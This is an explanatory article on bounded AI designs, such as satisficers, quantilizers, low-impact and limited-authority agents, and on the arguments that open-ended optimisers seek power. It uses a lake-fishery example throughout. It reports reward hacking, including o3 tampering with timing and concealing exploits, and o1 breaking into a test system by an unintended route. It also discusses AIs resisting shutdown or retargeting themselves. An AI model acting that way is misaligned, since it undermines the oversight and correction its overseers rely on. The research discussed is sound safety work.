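# Bounded AI designs: low-impact agents, AI services and tool AI as alternatives to open-ended optimisers

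## What it means to bound an AI system

A bounded AI design limits what an AI system aims at, how hard it searches for ways to achieve its aims, how much it changes the world in the process, or what it may do without asking. AI safety researchers contrast such designs with the open-ended optimiser, a system that picks whatever actions best advance its objective, with no limit on means and no point at which the result is good enough. A tool AI supplies information or plans and leaves people to act on them. Comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's model, would provide general capability through many separate services. A steward AI would keep specified conditions in one place within an acceptable range. Other proposals keep a single agent but change its goal, how it is scored, or how it responds to a shutdown order.

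The idea developed in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle nearly any intellectual task. The encyclopaedia entry *Task AGI* describes a system that follows human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. Its opposite is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Sovereign", a system that acts on its own to pursue long-term goals.

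### The lake

Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of its lake fishery. The lake can hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the townspeople also drink from it and go boating on it.

Most of the vocabulary for describing such an AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions give good results. The state is the description of the world that the system works from. An action is anything the system can do, the reward is a number that scores the result, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) describes a fishery in these terms, with the size of the stock as the state, a quota as the action and the actual catch as the reward.

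A policy for the lake is therefore a table or formula that gives a quota for each stock size. Policies with equal scores can leave the lake in different states. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021), a neural network trained on a simulated fishery earned a total reward over 100 runs that was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically optimal policy, but it kept slightly more fish in the water.

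Nobody knows next year's catch, so the system ranks quotas by expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A quota with a 90 per cent chance of landing 60 tonnes and a 10 per cent chance of landing nothing has an expected value of 54 tonnes. The system therefore chooses it over a quota certain to land 50 tonnes, even if landing nothing means that the stock has collapsed.

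Discounting makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the discount rate can change which plan scores higher. Suppose a lake holds 500 tonnes of fish and the stock grows by 50 tonnes a year. The boats can take 50 tonnes now and every year after, or all 500 at once. If each year's catch counts for 95 per cent of the previous year's, the steady harvest is worth 50/(1 − 0.95) = 1,000 tonnes, so it scores higher than taking all 500 at once. At 85 per cent, the steady harvest is worth only about 333 tonnes, so emptying the lake scores higher.

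Tonnes landed is also a poor stand-in for what the town wants. It is a proxy objective, the measurable target an AI gets in place of everything its designers care about. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) noted that such proxies are hard to specify and optimise, can break under pressure, and can have unintended consequences. The choice of state can do similar damage. If the state holds only the size of the stock, no policy can respond to murky water. Chapman and colleagues point out that the same learning method would arrive at a different policy if the state described the wider ecosystem, so whoever writes the description already has a good deal of power over the lake.

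An AI system that can only set fishing quotas for a lake has few ways to do harm. An open-ended optimiser with a budget and contractors, told to land as much fish as possible, might stock the lake with the fastest-growing species, fertilise the water until it was undrinkable, and close the lake to boats. However much fish it landed, it would not stop, and it would treat a council's ability to switch it off as a risk to next year's catch.

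### Four things a designer can limit

An obvious first step is to bound the AI's goal. An AI told to catch as many fish as possible can always try to catch more, whereas one told to catch forty tonnes by the end of October can reach its target and stop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, shows how a finite goal can still go wrong. Its example is the broomstick that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 otherwise. Filling the cauldron once is enough for the top score. But the broomstick maximises its *expected* score, and it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket makes it slightly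 more probable that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop. By the same reasoning, the lake AI would land 60 tonnes, and then 80, in case the scales read high.

Limiting search effort is meant to prevent this. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints it and stops, without trying to make tiny improvements to its score. According to the same entry, such a system could still have enormous effects if it came across an easy plan that turned whole galaxies into pink cars. In the lake example, poisoning the water and netting whatever floats up takes little ingenuity, so a system that accepts the first plan to yield forty tonnes may well find that one first.

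Penalising the AI for everything it changes besides the catch would count heavily against using the poison. This is a limit on effects, and it too can be imposed on its own. But an AI with no limit on effort would try as hard as it could to reduce its measured footprint to zero. Arbital predicts pathologies here too, since a hard enough search tends to break any measure with a subtle flaw. If a sensor near the pier measures water quality, the easiest way to get a perfect reading may be to clean only the water around the pier.

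An AI's authority is what it may do on its own initiative. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the user's role, which ranges from an operator who drives the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer. They argue that developers can choose the level deliberately. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. But limiting an agent's authority does not change its goal. An AI built to land as many fish as possible could need a warden's signature on every quota and still draw up the most extreme plans it can find, leaving only the warden's judgement to protect the lake.

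Feng and colleagues also distinguish an agent's autonomy from the tools it has. A program that runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy, even though it can affect very little if its only tool is a calculator. Limits on authority have to cover both what a system can access and when it must ask permission.

A system with a limited overall goal may still contain parts with open-ended goals, such as a subroutine that improves memory efficiency as far as possible. Arbital's *Limited AGI* therefore describes the ideal as a system that tries to do only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

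In practice, developers combine these limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy" on longer tasks. The scope lists the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and the points at which the model must pause. It always includes a timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. In one example, the model is arranging a business trip to London. It proposes flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, a spending limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, then waits for the user's approval before booking. The goal is finite, the budget and deadline put some limit on the model's effort and effects, and its authority comes from the user.

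OpenAI suggests recording an AI system's scope in a form that software can check and enforce. Without that, the scope is an instruction that the model has learned to follow more or less well, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match its Model Spec. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec changed control of side effects from a rule that nobody could override to a default that users can, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It also added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

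### Intelligence is a separate matter

None of the four bounds limits intelligence. The lake AI could understand fish better than any living biologist and still have a forty-tonne goal, a short search, a small footprint and a warden to ask. Limiting effort comes closest, because a search that stops early may miss the best plan, but the system is no less able, just as a chess grandmaster with ten seconds left on the clock plays worse without losing any skill.

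*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades what an agent can do on one scale and what an organisation allows it to do on another. The capability grade informs the permission grade but does not determine it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties and argues that the danger lies in systems with high levels of all three.

A little evidence suggests that tighter limits on a system's authority can also help it complete tasks. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a model working with restricted actions, validation checks and confirmation steps completed 23 of 25 tasks. With more actions available, fewer checks and no confirmations, it completed 17 and made two unsafe changes. The trial was small and limited to business software, and the checks may have helped simply by catching bad commands early, so it gives little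 reason to expect the same result in other settings.

This sense of "bounded" is easy to confuse with the one in "bounded rationality", a term from the economist Herbert Simon that *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies to AI agents. Simon's term refers to the fact that no real agent can work out the best policy over all possible futures, so it has to settle for one that looks adequate. This is also true of an open-ended optimiser, which has limited computing power and may respond by acquiring more.

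*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay from early 2025, proposes limiting a system's ability. The system would be strong enough in one domain to be very valuable but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. The essay gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an existing example. A designer could combine this restriction with any of the four limits, but it differs from them because it gives up broad ability, which they try to keep.

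### Steering and tending

Designs also differ in whether the AI steers outcomes or tends conditions. An AI that steers outcomes chooses actions for the future they bring about. For example, it forecasts the result of each possible fishing quota and picks the one with the best score. An AI that tends conditions keeps named variables within a range and leaves outcomes to others. It might keep the fish stock between 400 and 700 tonnes and the nitrate in the water below the limit for drinking. The townspeople then decide how much to fish, sell or sail within those conditions.

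The difference shows in the scoring. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which is about a machine's regulation of its own internal variables, gives each variable a preferred range from v_min to v_max and attaches a cost to leaving it. The simplest cost of this kind, for a stock of v tonnes, is

c(v) = max(0, v_min − v, v − v_max).

If the target range is 400 to 700 tonnes, a stock of 350 or 750 tonnes incurs a penalty of 50. Within the range the penalty is zero, so no stock size is better than another. A reward for tonnes landed has no range over which it stays constant. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* finds target ranges like this one throughout biology, where too much food or warmth harms an organism on the same measure as too little.

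Still, maintaining a set point differs from maximising only in degree. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves that an agent can maintain a set point by maximising reward. If the agent is rewarded for every reduction in its distance d from the set point, its total discounted reward V and total discounted deviation J satisfy V = d + ln(γ)·J, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Because the present distance d is already fixed and ln(γ) is negative, any policy that maximises V also minimises J. Formally, then, an AI that maintains a set point is a maximiser, and describing its goal as maintenance does not by itself limit how far it will go to stay at that point.

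Some tending goals can't be converted into a single reward to maximise. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats biological drives as minimum criteria to satisfy, and draws on a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues about goals that combine an aim with a limit on risk. Suppose a town wants as much fish as it can get with at most a 1 per cent chance of fouling the water. Plan A lands 80 tonnes at a 2 per cent risk, which is over the limit, so the town chooses plan B, which lands 30 tonnes at 1 per cent. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the town carries out its chosen plan or stays ashore. Plan A then has an expected catch of 40 tonnes at a 1 per cent risk and plan B has 15 tonnes at half a per cent, so the town prefers A. Mixing the same safe option into both plans has reversed the town's preference, which can never happen to a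 system that maximises the expected value of a single reward.

Where a system falls between the two ends depends on how far ahead it plans, how much it works by influencing people's behaviour, and whether it still gains anything once conditions are acceptable. A thermostat is close to pure tending. An agent that Strnad and colleagues built in 2019, and that Chapman and colleagues describe, is a borderline case. Its task resembles tending, since it must keep a simulated Earth within planetary boundaries, the limits of what the biosphere can stand. But its reward is the distance from the boundary, so it always gains by moving further away, and it acts through carbon taxes, energy subsidies and nature protection policy for the whole simulated world.

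Fisheries management has another borderline case. The precautionary rule in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) needs only two stock levels and a maximum fishing rate. The two levels are 40 and 80 per cent of a reference stock, so if the reference stock for the lake is 500 tonnes, they are 200 and 400 tonnes. The rule allows no fishing below 200 tonnes. Between 200 and 400 tonnes the permitted rate rises linearly to its maximum, where it stays for larger stocks. If the maximum is 10 per cent a year, a stock of 300 tonnes allows a rate of 5 per cent, or 15 tonnes a year.

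An AI that applies this rule needs no forecast. But the numbers in the rule come from working out which constant fishing rate gives the best yield, so whoever chose them was steering. The AI is mostly tending if the town council sets the numbers and the AI only applies them, but it is indirectly steering again if it may refit them every spring to raise the average catch.

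## The argument against open-ended optimisers

The main argument for limiting AI systems is that an open-ended optimiser could do great damage even if nobody gave it a harmful goal. It has four premises:

1. Any objective that people write down leaves out things they value.
2. Strong optimisation of an incomplete objective drives whatever it leaves out to extremes.
3. Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful.
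4. Advanced AI will be enough like an open-ended optimiser for this to matter.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, we should expect the lake to yield plenty of fish and be unfit for anything else. If premise 3 also holds, the AI has reason to stop the town from stepping in. Premise 4 makes the argument apply to systems that companies might build.

### What objectives leave out

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. An ideal contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily so, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the same is true of the objectives people give to AI. Some omissions are oversights, but many occur because what matters is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example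 of a website that recommends content. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue, but the diversity of the content is harder to measure, and the well-being of the community is extremely hard to measure.

Contracts between people mostly work anyway, because law and custom fill the gaps. A company with a licence to catch forty tonnes of fish knows that it may not poison the lake to get them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on law and custom as people do. The written objective would still be incomplete, but the system would no longer treat it as its only instructions.

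Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a very intelligent AI may well work out what the town meant and carry on regardless. If it searches for the plan with the highest score, and people's disapproval doesn't lower the score, then predicting their disapproval doesn't change which plan it picks. It's also not clear that an AI could avoid the problem by learning people's preferences instead of following a formula. The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this is no easier than constructing a good proxy. So premise 1 looks secure for anything as complicated as a town's interests, though not for a closed task such as winning at chess.

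### Pushing what is left out to extremes

An incomplete objective does not always cause harm. A town could measure only its fish catch for decades and still have a clean lake. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for the conditions under which leaving things out of an objective does cause harm.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility U rises with each of them. The AI's proxy objective depends on only J of these attributes, where J < L. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and raising any attribute uses some of them up. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The AI may take any route through the feasible states, provided its proxy score eventually approaches the highest possible value.

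According to their first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. If water quality settled above its floor, for example, the AI could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on slightly more fish. This would raise its score, so it would not have finished optimising.

To see this on the lake, suppose the town scores its catch f, its water quality w and its boating b, and values their total, U = f + w + b. The constraint is

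2^f + 2^w + 2^b ≤ 24,

which means that each extra point on any scale uses twice as much of the lake's capacity as the point before. The town rewards its AI for f alone.

| Stage | Catch | Water | Boating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Water and boating traded for fish | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| End state if the floors are 0 | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
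| End state if the floors are −5 | 4.58 | −5 | −5 | −5.42 |

At first the AI helps by using spare capacity to raise the catch, until the lake is as good as it can be, at a total of 9. A conscientious town official would stop there, but the AI continues because its score is still rising. With floors of −5, the town loses ten points of water and boating for the last 0.12 points of catch.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of affordable states worth at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than u. The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if the damage is unlimited in the following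 sense. For any u, however low, any increasing proxy that omits something, and any attribute it omits, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that full optimisation ends with utility at or below u. The lake meets the condition because the catch can never exceed about 4.585, whatever the AI sacrifices for it, while the losses can keep growing.

The result doesn't depend on how the AI searches or on which attributes the designers pick. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with the recommendation website, giving it four attributes and trying every pair as the proxy. Optimising any pair eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

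Neth finds two faults with the compactness condition. First, the condition predicts harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. Suppose the lake starts in a poor state, with a catch of 2 and with water and boating at 1 each, for a total of 4. If the floors are 0, full optimisation of the catch raises the total to 4.46, so the town is better off. Second, the condition rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly go wrong even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

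Neth offers a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute that the proxy omits is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave people worse off than doing nothing. The healthy lake in the table meets this condition even with floors of 0, because the best total the town could reach without any water quality is about 7.05, and it already has 8.

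This is a more believable condition than compactness, since few people would trade away all their clean water for any quantity of fish. But both results describe where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there. An AI that stops early, or lacks the means to go far, may do only good.

Current models do exploit gaps in their objectives. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. It instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timing. On one set of machine-learning research tasks, o3 did something similar in about 30 per cent of its runs. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Neth cites, found that models also tend to conceal such exploits in coding and problem-solving. The only damage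 in these cases was a few worthless test scores. The cases show that optimisation leads models to exploit what an objective leaves out, but they are weak evidence for the extremes in the theorems.

### Why most goals make power useful

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for premise 3 using the example of a chess robot. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any plan that lets this happen scores very badly. More computers, more energy and better software would improve its play. It also has reason to keep anyone from changing its goal, since a future version with a different goal would not play chess. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies drives, meaning that they appear "unless explicitly counteracted". He applied the same reasoning to simple safeguards in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If rewriting its own code would improve its play,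 the robot would treat a barrier around the code as another problem to solve.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because these make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to file their tax returns, but do so because not filing would interfere with their other goals.

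The thesis has exceptions, several of which Bostrom pointed out. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that lacks the technology to exploit new resources, or faces rivals as strong as itself, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. The worrying case is a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and could acquire resources easily. Even the goal of making 32 paperclips might not restrain it, because, like Arbital's broomstick, it could always use more resources to check its work.

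Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. Being unplugged isn't a move in chess, so the program can't plan to avoid it. This is right about chess programs, but it doesn't apply to a system that plans in the physical world. An AI that hires contractors and schedules pumps, for example, needs a model of that world that includes its own power supply.

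Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. Suppose the lake AI's future can end in four ways. Either the council switches it off for good, or it keeps running and the lake settles permanently into a state dominated by perch, trout or pike. The AI maximises only its long-run average reward. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four endings in 24 different orders. Being switched off gets the top reward in 6 of them, and in the other 18 the best policy avoids shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is usually best because three of the four endings require the AI to keep running, and this result does not depend on any fear of death.

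The general proof relies on a symmetry. Take any reward function that makes being switched off the best ending, and swap the reward for that ending with the reward for perch. Perch is now the best ending. Each reward function that makes shutdown best can therefore be paired with one that makes perch best, which leaves those that make trout or pike best unpaired. Turner and colleagues proved that this argument works whenever the options open after one action contain a copy of the options open after another. At least as many rearrangements of any reward function then favour the action with more options as favour the other.

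They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ, it is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best total reward the agent can obtain from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards fall at random between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, because it gets whatever reward its one state happens to carry. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws.

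"Most" in this theorem means most rearrangements of the rewards, but designers don't choose rewards by rearranging them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify. Their proof also covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many, fully observable states. They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense.

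*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removed the requirement that the agent be optimal. The result now requires only that someone can redirect the agent's choices by changing a setting, such as its utility function. It therefore applies much more broadly, since almost any useful AI can be redirected this way.

Neither theorem shows that a trained system will seek power. During training, reward is a signal that adjusts a neural network, and the network need not end up with reward as its goal. Turner came to see ignoring this distinction as a serious mistake in the original paper and added a disclaimer. Turner stands by the theorems but now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI safety. In the 2022 thesis, Turner put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent, unless the field changed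 course. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about alignment.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the argument to trained agents. It assumes that an agent has learned one of the goals compatible with its behaviour in training. Given some further simplifications, the agent will probably avoid shutdown if it faces that choice in a new situation. How much this matters for real systems depends on whether training leaves goals distributed as the proof assumes.

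Philosophers have questioned the step from "useful" to "likely". J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires and works out what standard decision theory would have her do. She is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or leave her more options later. These biases can conflict, as when a pumping station would give the lake AI more options but make the lake's future harder to predict. Gallow admits to having no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

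Critics of Gallow's draft replied that Sia's desires are too random, because how much she values one possible world has no bearing on how much she values a similar one. An AI that values fish, by contrast, will value them in nearly every world, and more resources will help in most of them. Gallow asked in response which distribution of desires the critics would use instead. The question is a fair one for Turner and colleagues too, since both results depend heavily on the choice of distribution and nobody will choose an AI's goal at random.

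Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that certain means would raise the chance of achieving most goals, and that agents will pursue those means. Owning every farm upstream would help with almost any plan for the lake, but the AI wouldn't necessarily try to seize them, because doing so might take too many resources or damage something else it values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the related point that agents can seek power without taking it to extremes. States, for example, seek power but don't necessarily obliterate their competitors.

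Bostrom would reply that taking resources gets easier as technology improves, so even a slight gain could justify a superintelligence in taking a great deal. Turner's thesis contains a similar result, that the share of goals that favour taking power grows with the amount of power at stake. Both arguments are about very capable systems in unusually strong positions, and they give much less reason to expect a moderately capable AI with a budget to seize farms.

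Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute one item on Bostrom's list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, but if the lake AI gives up its interest in fish in April, it has no such goal to neglect after that. Their conclusion conflicts with Gallow's finding of a bias towards keeping desires. If they are right, reprogramming an AI may be easier than Omohundro feared, though their argument doesn't apply to self-preservation or the pursuit of resources.

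### Will advanced AI be an optimiser of this kind?

Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a maximiser, whatever it was like at first. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel only to return to where it started. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so an AI that can modify itself will want to remove them first. According to Omohundro, only agents that behave as if they were maximising expected utility are safe from exploitation.

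Bostrom found such arguments less convincing. An agent with inconsistent probabilities will lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it doesn't stand to lose much if it expects to meet no bookmakers or has a policy of never betting. It may even save effort by leaving its beliefs inconsistent.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and denied that anyone had proved the claim. The theorems people cite show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, one can describe it as maximising expected utility. They don't show that an agent that breaks an axiom must end up worse off by its own standards. Thornley's main example is completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

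Suppose the lake AI has no preference between 30 tonnes of fish with clear water and either 50 or 49 tonnes with cloudy water. It might swap the 50 tonnes for the 30, then swap the 30 for the 49, and end up with cloudy water again and one tonne less fish. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, so no one can exploit it this way, even though its preferences are still incomplete.

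John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences might not last. They pictured an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members can each veto any change. In the lake AI, one member would care about fish and another about clear water. The two might both expect to gain by agreeing in advance that each will give up some of its vetoes. After enough of these bargains, the committee would act like a single maximiser. This is a reasonable worry about agents that can foresee such bargains and bind themselves to them, but it doesn't prove that all advanced AI would become maximisers.

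Coherence also matters less than the debate might suggest. As Neth points out, an AI that obeys all the axioms maximises some utility function, but the axioms don't restrict which one. The function could lead the AI to kill everyone, or it could assign the highest utility to sitting idle for an afternoon.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for premise 4 without relying on coherence theorems. Companies train AI to solve harder and harder problems. A system that gives up at the first obstacle won't cure cancer, so training favours persistence, planning and initiative. Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already begun. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a server and retrieve hidden text, but the server failed to start.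 The model found another way into the test system and retrieved the text from there. Its developers had trained it to solve problems in general, with no special training in hacking.

They add that the resulting drives needn't match what the developers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it gave them separate desires for hot meals, sharper axes and attractive mates. These desires served reproduction well for a long time, until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Similarly, an AI might acquire drives that help with its training tasks but lead to quite different behaviour once it is more capable.

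Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some hard problems may not need such systems. Alzheimer's disease, for example, might yield to simple drug discoveries. Their analogy with evolution is also open to dispute. Eric Drexler argues that training doesn't select for survival as evolution did. Persistence within a task is also different from persistence without end. A good plumber will try six ways to stop a leak, but will go home once it is fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to expect training to produce persistence within a task, but their argument that it will produce endless persistence rests mostly on the analogy with evolution. Premise 4 is therefore the least certain of the four, and the one designers have most power to make false.

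### Where each limit would break the argument

Limiting an AI's goal, effort, effects or authority does not make its objective complete, so all these limits address the later premises rather than premise 1.

A finite goal with a deadline weakens premise 3, because extra power is less useful for achieving it. Some incentive to gain power remains, as the 32 paperclips example shows, so a limited goal also needs a limit on effort.

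Limiting effort makes premise 4 false by design, and it can stop the AI before it makes the damaging trades that premise 2 describes. In the table, an AI that settled for a catch of 3 would have left the lake at its best. But Turner's later theorem still applies to some satisficers (systems that accept any result above a threshold). If the lake AI picks at random among the good-enough endings, and most of those require it to keep running, it will usually avoid being switched off.

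A limit on effects counters premise 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the AI holds every omitted attribute at its present level, and its proxy scores the named attributes the way people value them, any gain in its score is a real gain for people. With water and boating fixed at 3, the lake AI can raise the catch to 3 but no higher. The difficulty is getting an AI to hold constant many things that nobody has written down.

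Limits on authority let people intervene before optimisation goes too far. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version of the model, people can change the proxy or switch the AI off at regular intervals. If the AI might wreck the water for a trivial gain in fish, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. People can do better if the AI damages the water only where this produces more fish, and if it changes the lake slowly compared with how often they check. The town can then keep rewarding whichever attributes currently yield the most benefit for the resources they use, and each step will be an improvement until no further trade is worthwhile.

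Neth objects that this requires the town to measure all the things it had left out because they were hard to measure. A less demanding rule is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, but that may be too late, since fertiliser that the AI spreads this spring may not turn the lake green until next year. Both rules also depend on the AI letting people change its objective or turn it off, and premise 3 gives a reason to doubt that it would. Limiting the AI's authority does not remove its incentive to resist, so the limit has to work despite that incentive.

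## Limiting how hard an AI pursues its goal

Giving a maximiser a goal that it can fully meet won't stop it from optimising without end, because it always gains from being a little more certain of success. Suppose the AI managing the lake fishery scores 1 for landing 100 tonnes this year and 0 for less, and ordinary quotas give it a 99.9 per cent chance. It might still buy a second fleet in case the first one sinks, then lease the neighbouring lake in case the fish die. Money doesn't count in its score, so any purchase that improves its chances is worth making.

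The town could deduct points from the AI's score for the money it spends. If it lost 0.001 points for every £10,000, it would stop spending once another £10,000 raised its chances of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It would still be a maximiser, though, and it would now favour any method the penalty didn't cover. Several researchers have therefore tried to change how the AI chooses between actions instead of how those actions are scored.

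### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold, but people use the word for two rules. One rule caps the score, so any catch above 40 tonnes counts as 40. The AI maximises the expected capped score, which makes it a maximiser with a finite goal again. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) instead puts the threshold on the expected score, so any plan with an expected catch of at least 40 tonnes is acceptable and the AI has no reason to improve on it.

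The two rules can lead to very different choices. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 1,000 tonnes of fish in the lake and a 95 per cent chance of catching nothing. Its expected catch is 50 tonnes, so it passes Armstrong's threshold. Under the capped score it is worth only 2 tonnes, far less than a safe catch of 40. Armstrong's satisficer may therefore accept a reckless gamble, even though it no longer seeks the best possible result.

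Armstrong was more worried about another plan a satisficer could accept, which is to build a maximiser. On average, a maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer because it never passes up a better option. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold through some complicated strategy, it could also get there by creating a maximiser, or rewriting itself as one, and letting the maximiser work out the strategy. For an AI that can edit its own code, this may be much easier than working out the strategy itself.

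A commenter supplied a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show. She gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would choose the 10 and could expect 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

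Other commenters pointed out that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the 9 paperclips. Armstrong took this to mean that she would already be behaving like a maximiser. That is true in this game, where only one strategy reaches the threshold. With a lower threshold, several strategies would reach it, and she would have no reason to prefer the highest-scoring one.

Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a satisficer may find a maximiser acceptable, but not that it will prefer one. Its behaviour depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the definition doesn't specify. Requiring it to stay above the threshold for ever doesn't help either. Armstrong noted that such an AI could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since its expected score can't fall if it receives no new information.

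### Picking at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a specific rule for choosing a plan, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, a list of possible plans with a probability for each, which might reflect how likely a human manager would be to adopt that plan. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q at 10 per cent, it picks from the top tenth.

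The rule comes with a guarantee. Call the trusted distribution γ, so that γ(a) is the probability of plan a. The quantilizer throws out every plan below its cut-off. The plans that remain have a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. If several plans tie at the cut-off, they can share the leftover probability in proportion to γ, as in the version that *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* uses. Either way, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) of choosing any plan satisfies

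Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm we would expect from drawing a plan straight from the trusted distribution. The designers don't have to write down the harm function c or know which plans are harmful, so the guarantee is useful when their objective leaves things out.

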